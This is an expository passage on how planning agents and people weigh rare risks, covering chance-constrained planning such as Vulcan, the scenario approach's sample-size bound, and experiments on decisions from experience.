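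An agent with clipped rewards is still a consistent expected-utility maximizer. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory even imply that utility is bounded, though they don't require a bound as low as the one clipping sets.

As an agent that discounts tails trims a larger share of outcomes from each end, the value it calculates approaches the median, which is roughly what an agent learns using a Huber loss with a small threshold.

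### Stating the tolerated probability

Engineers who want an agent to accept small risks can specify how much risk is acceptable with a *chance constraint*, such as the cap that Brázdil and colleagues use. It limits the probability of failure, and the agent maximizes its reward within that limit. With a limit of 0.01 and no separate penalty for a crash, the agent takes the shortcut, as a naive discounter would.

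A fixed limit can be too rigid. In *Vulcan*, Ayton and Williams (2018) give the example of an underwater vehicle collecting samples in the oceans of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. A low limit keeps it away from obstacles even when the best samples are near them, while a high limit lets it go close to obstacles for samples that are only slightly better. Ayton and Williams therefore let the limit rise with the expected reward, but more and more slowly. Designers might, for example, allow a crash probability of 0.05% for a reward of 1 and 0.2% for a reward of 20. The agent would then refuse the original shortcut but accept one with a reward of 20.

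The planner Vulcan uses Monte Carlo tree search and checks each history against a condition strict enough to keep the whole policy's probability of failure within a set limit. In tests it ran 50 to 600 times faster than methods that explore every state, and its policies were on average only a few percent worse than the best possible. It planned for a problem with about 35 trillion states in three minutes. If Vulcan stops early, it may have checked some unlikely outcomes only partway, and these may include the dangerous ones. The limit also applies to the probability of failure in the model, which may be lower than the real probability.

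The *scenario approach*, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed for control engineering, connects the tolerated risk directly to the number of samples. Suppose an engineer draws N scenarios and picks the highest speed at which a car avoids a collision in all of them. The engineer first states a tolerated collision probability, ε, and an acceptable chance, β, that the chosen speed will exceed it. A sufficient number of scenarios is

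N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d),

where d is the number of quantities that the engineer can adjust. The formula applies to convex problems, in which any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable.

For ε = 0.001, β = 0.05 and one adjustable quantity, the formula gives about 8,000 scenarios. An exact calculation for this case requires only (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, or about 3,000 scenarios, which matches the rule of three. With ten adjustable quantities, the formula gives about 26,000. Still with ten quantities, reducing β from 5% to one in a million less than doubles that number, to about 47,600.

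The same calculation shows how much risk a planner accepts when its designer chooses N according to the time available. A hundred safe scenarios can rule out only crash probabilities above 3%. A designer who would never specify a crash probability of up to 3% as acceptable may still build a planner that can offer no better assurance. The scenario approach requires the designer to choose a risk level before choosing N, although it doesn't make the samples more informative. Its guarantee covers only the distribution that produced the scenarios.

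### Decisions from experience

People who learn about risks by sampling choose much as the planner does. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which 100 students chose between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the probabilities. The others saw two unmarked buttons, each of which showed a random payoff when pressed. They could press both as often as they liked before choosing one for a real payment.

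One choice was between a 2.5% chance of 32 points and a 25% chance of 3 points. The 32-point gamble has a slightly higher expected value, and 64% of the students who read the odds chose it, compared with 12% of those who sampled. In another choice, between 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of 32 points, 18 of the 25 students who sampled never saw the 32. Students usually stopped after about 15 draws across both buttons, and 78% saw the rare event less often than expected from its probability. Hertwig and colleagues counted any probability up to 20% as rare, so these events were far more common than the crash on the shortcut.

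They proposed that choices from experience need a separate theory. *Prospect theory*, the leading account of how people choose when they know the odds, predicts that people give small probabilities too much weight, whereas these students seemed to give them too little. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, replied that the effect came almost entirely from sampling error, because small samples tend to underrepresent rare events. If 100 people draw eight times from each of the first pair of gambles, about 82 will never see the 32 points, while only 10 will never see the 3 points. Most of them will therefore see a choice between nothing and a chance of 3 points.

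Fox and Hadar reanalysed the original data using the frequencies that each student had seen, and most choices then agreed with prospect theory. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The median correlation between the estimates and the observed frequencies was 0.97. On this account, people are like a planner with a small sample, except that they overweight the rare events they do see.

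Sampling error may not be the whole explanation. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, removed it by having students draw all 100 balls from each of two boxes, one at a time, before choosing a box for a single paid draw. The students could keep a tally, and most did. Barron and Ursino had adjusted the prizes so that each student should have been nearly indifferent between the boxes. These students chose the box with the rarer but larger prize only 38% of the time, compared with 56% for students who read the odds.

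In a second experiment, 24 students chose 100 times between losing 3 points for certain and a 15% chance of losing 20. After each choice they saw the results of both options. They took the risky option 74% of the time. In the second half, the researchers also asked them to estimate the chance of the 20-point loss. Their estimates averaged 27%, although the loss had occurred in only about 16% of the rounds so far. The students seemed to overestimate the chance of the loss and still choose as if it were unlikely.

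The sequence of results weakens this evidence somewhat. All the students saw the same sequence, and ten of its fifteen losses came in the first 41 rounds. Over the last 50 rounds, the risky option lost 100 points in total and the safe one lost 150, so students who paid more attention to recent results had a good reason to take the risk.

Barron and Ursino suggest that people base each choice on a few outcomes they remember. Someone who has seen a 10% event at its correct frequency but recalls only five outcomes will not recall the event 59% of the time. A planner with a complete record would make the same mistake if it drew only five past episodes for each decision. But Barron and Ursino also cite an experiment by Tim Rakow and colleagues in which the underweighting of rare outcomes disappeared when people watched a sequence of outcomes without choosing what to sample. If people always relied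 on a few remembered outcomes, it is hard to see why watching passively would make a difference.
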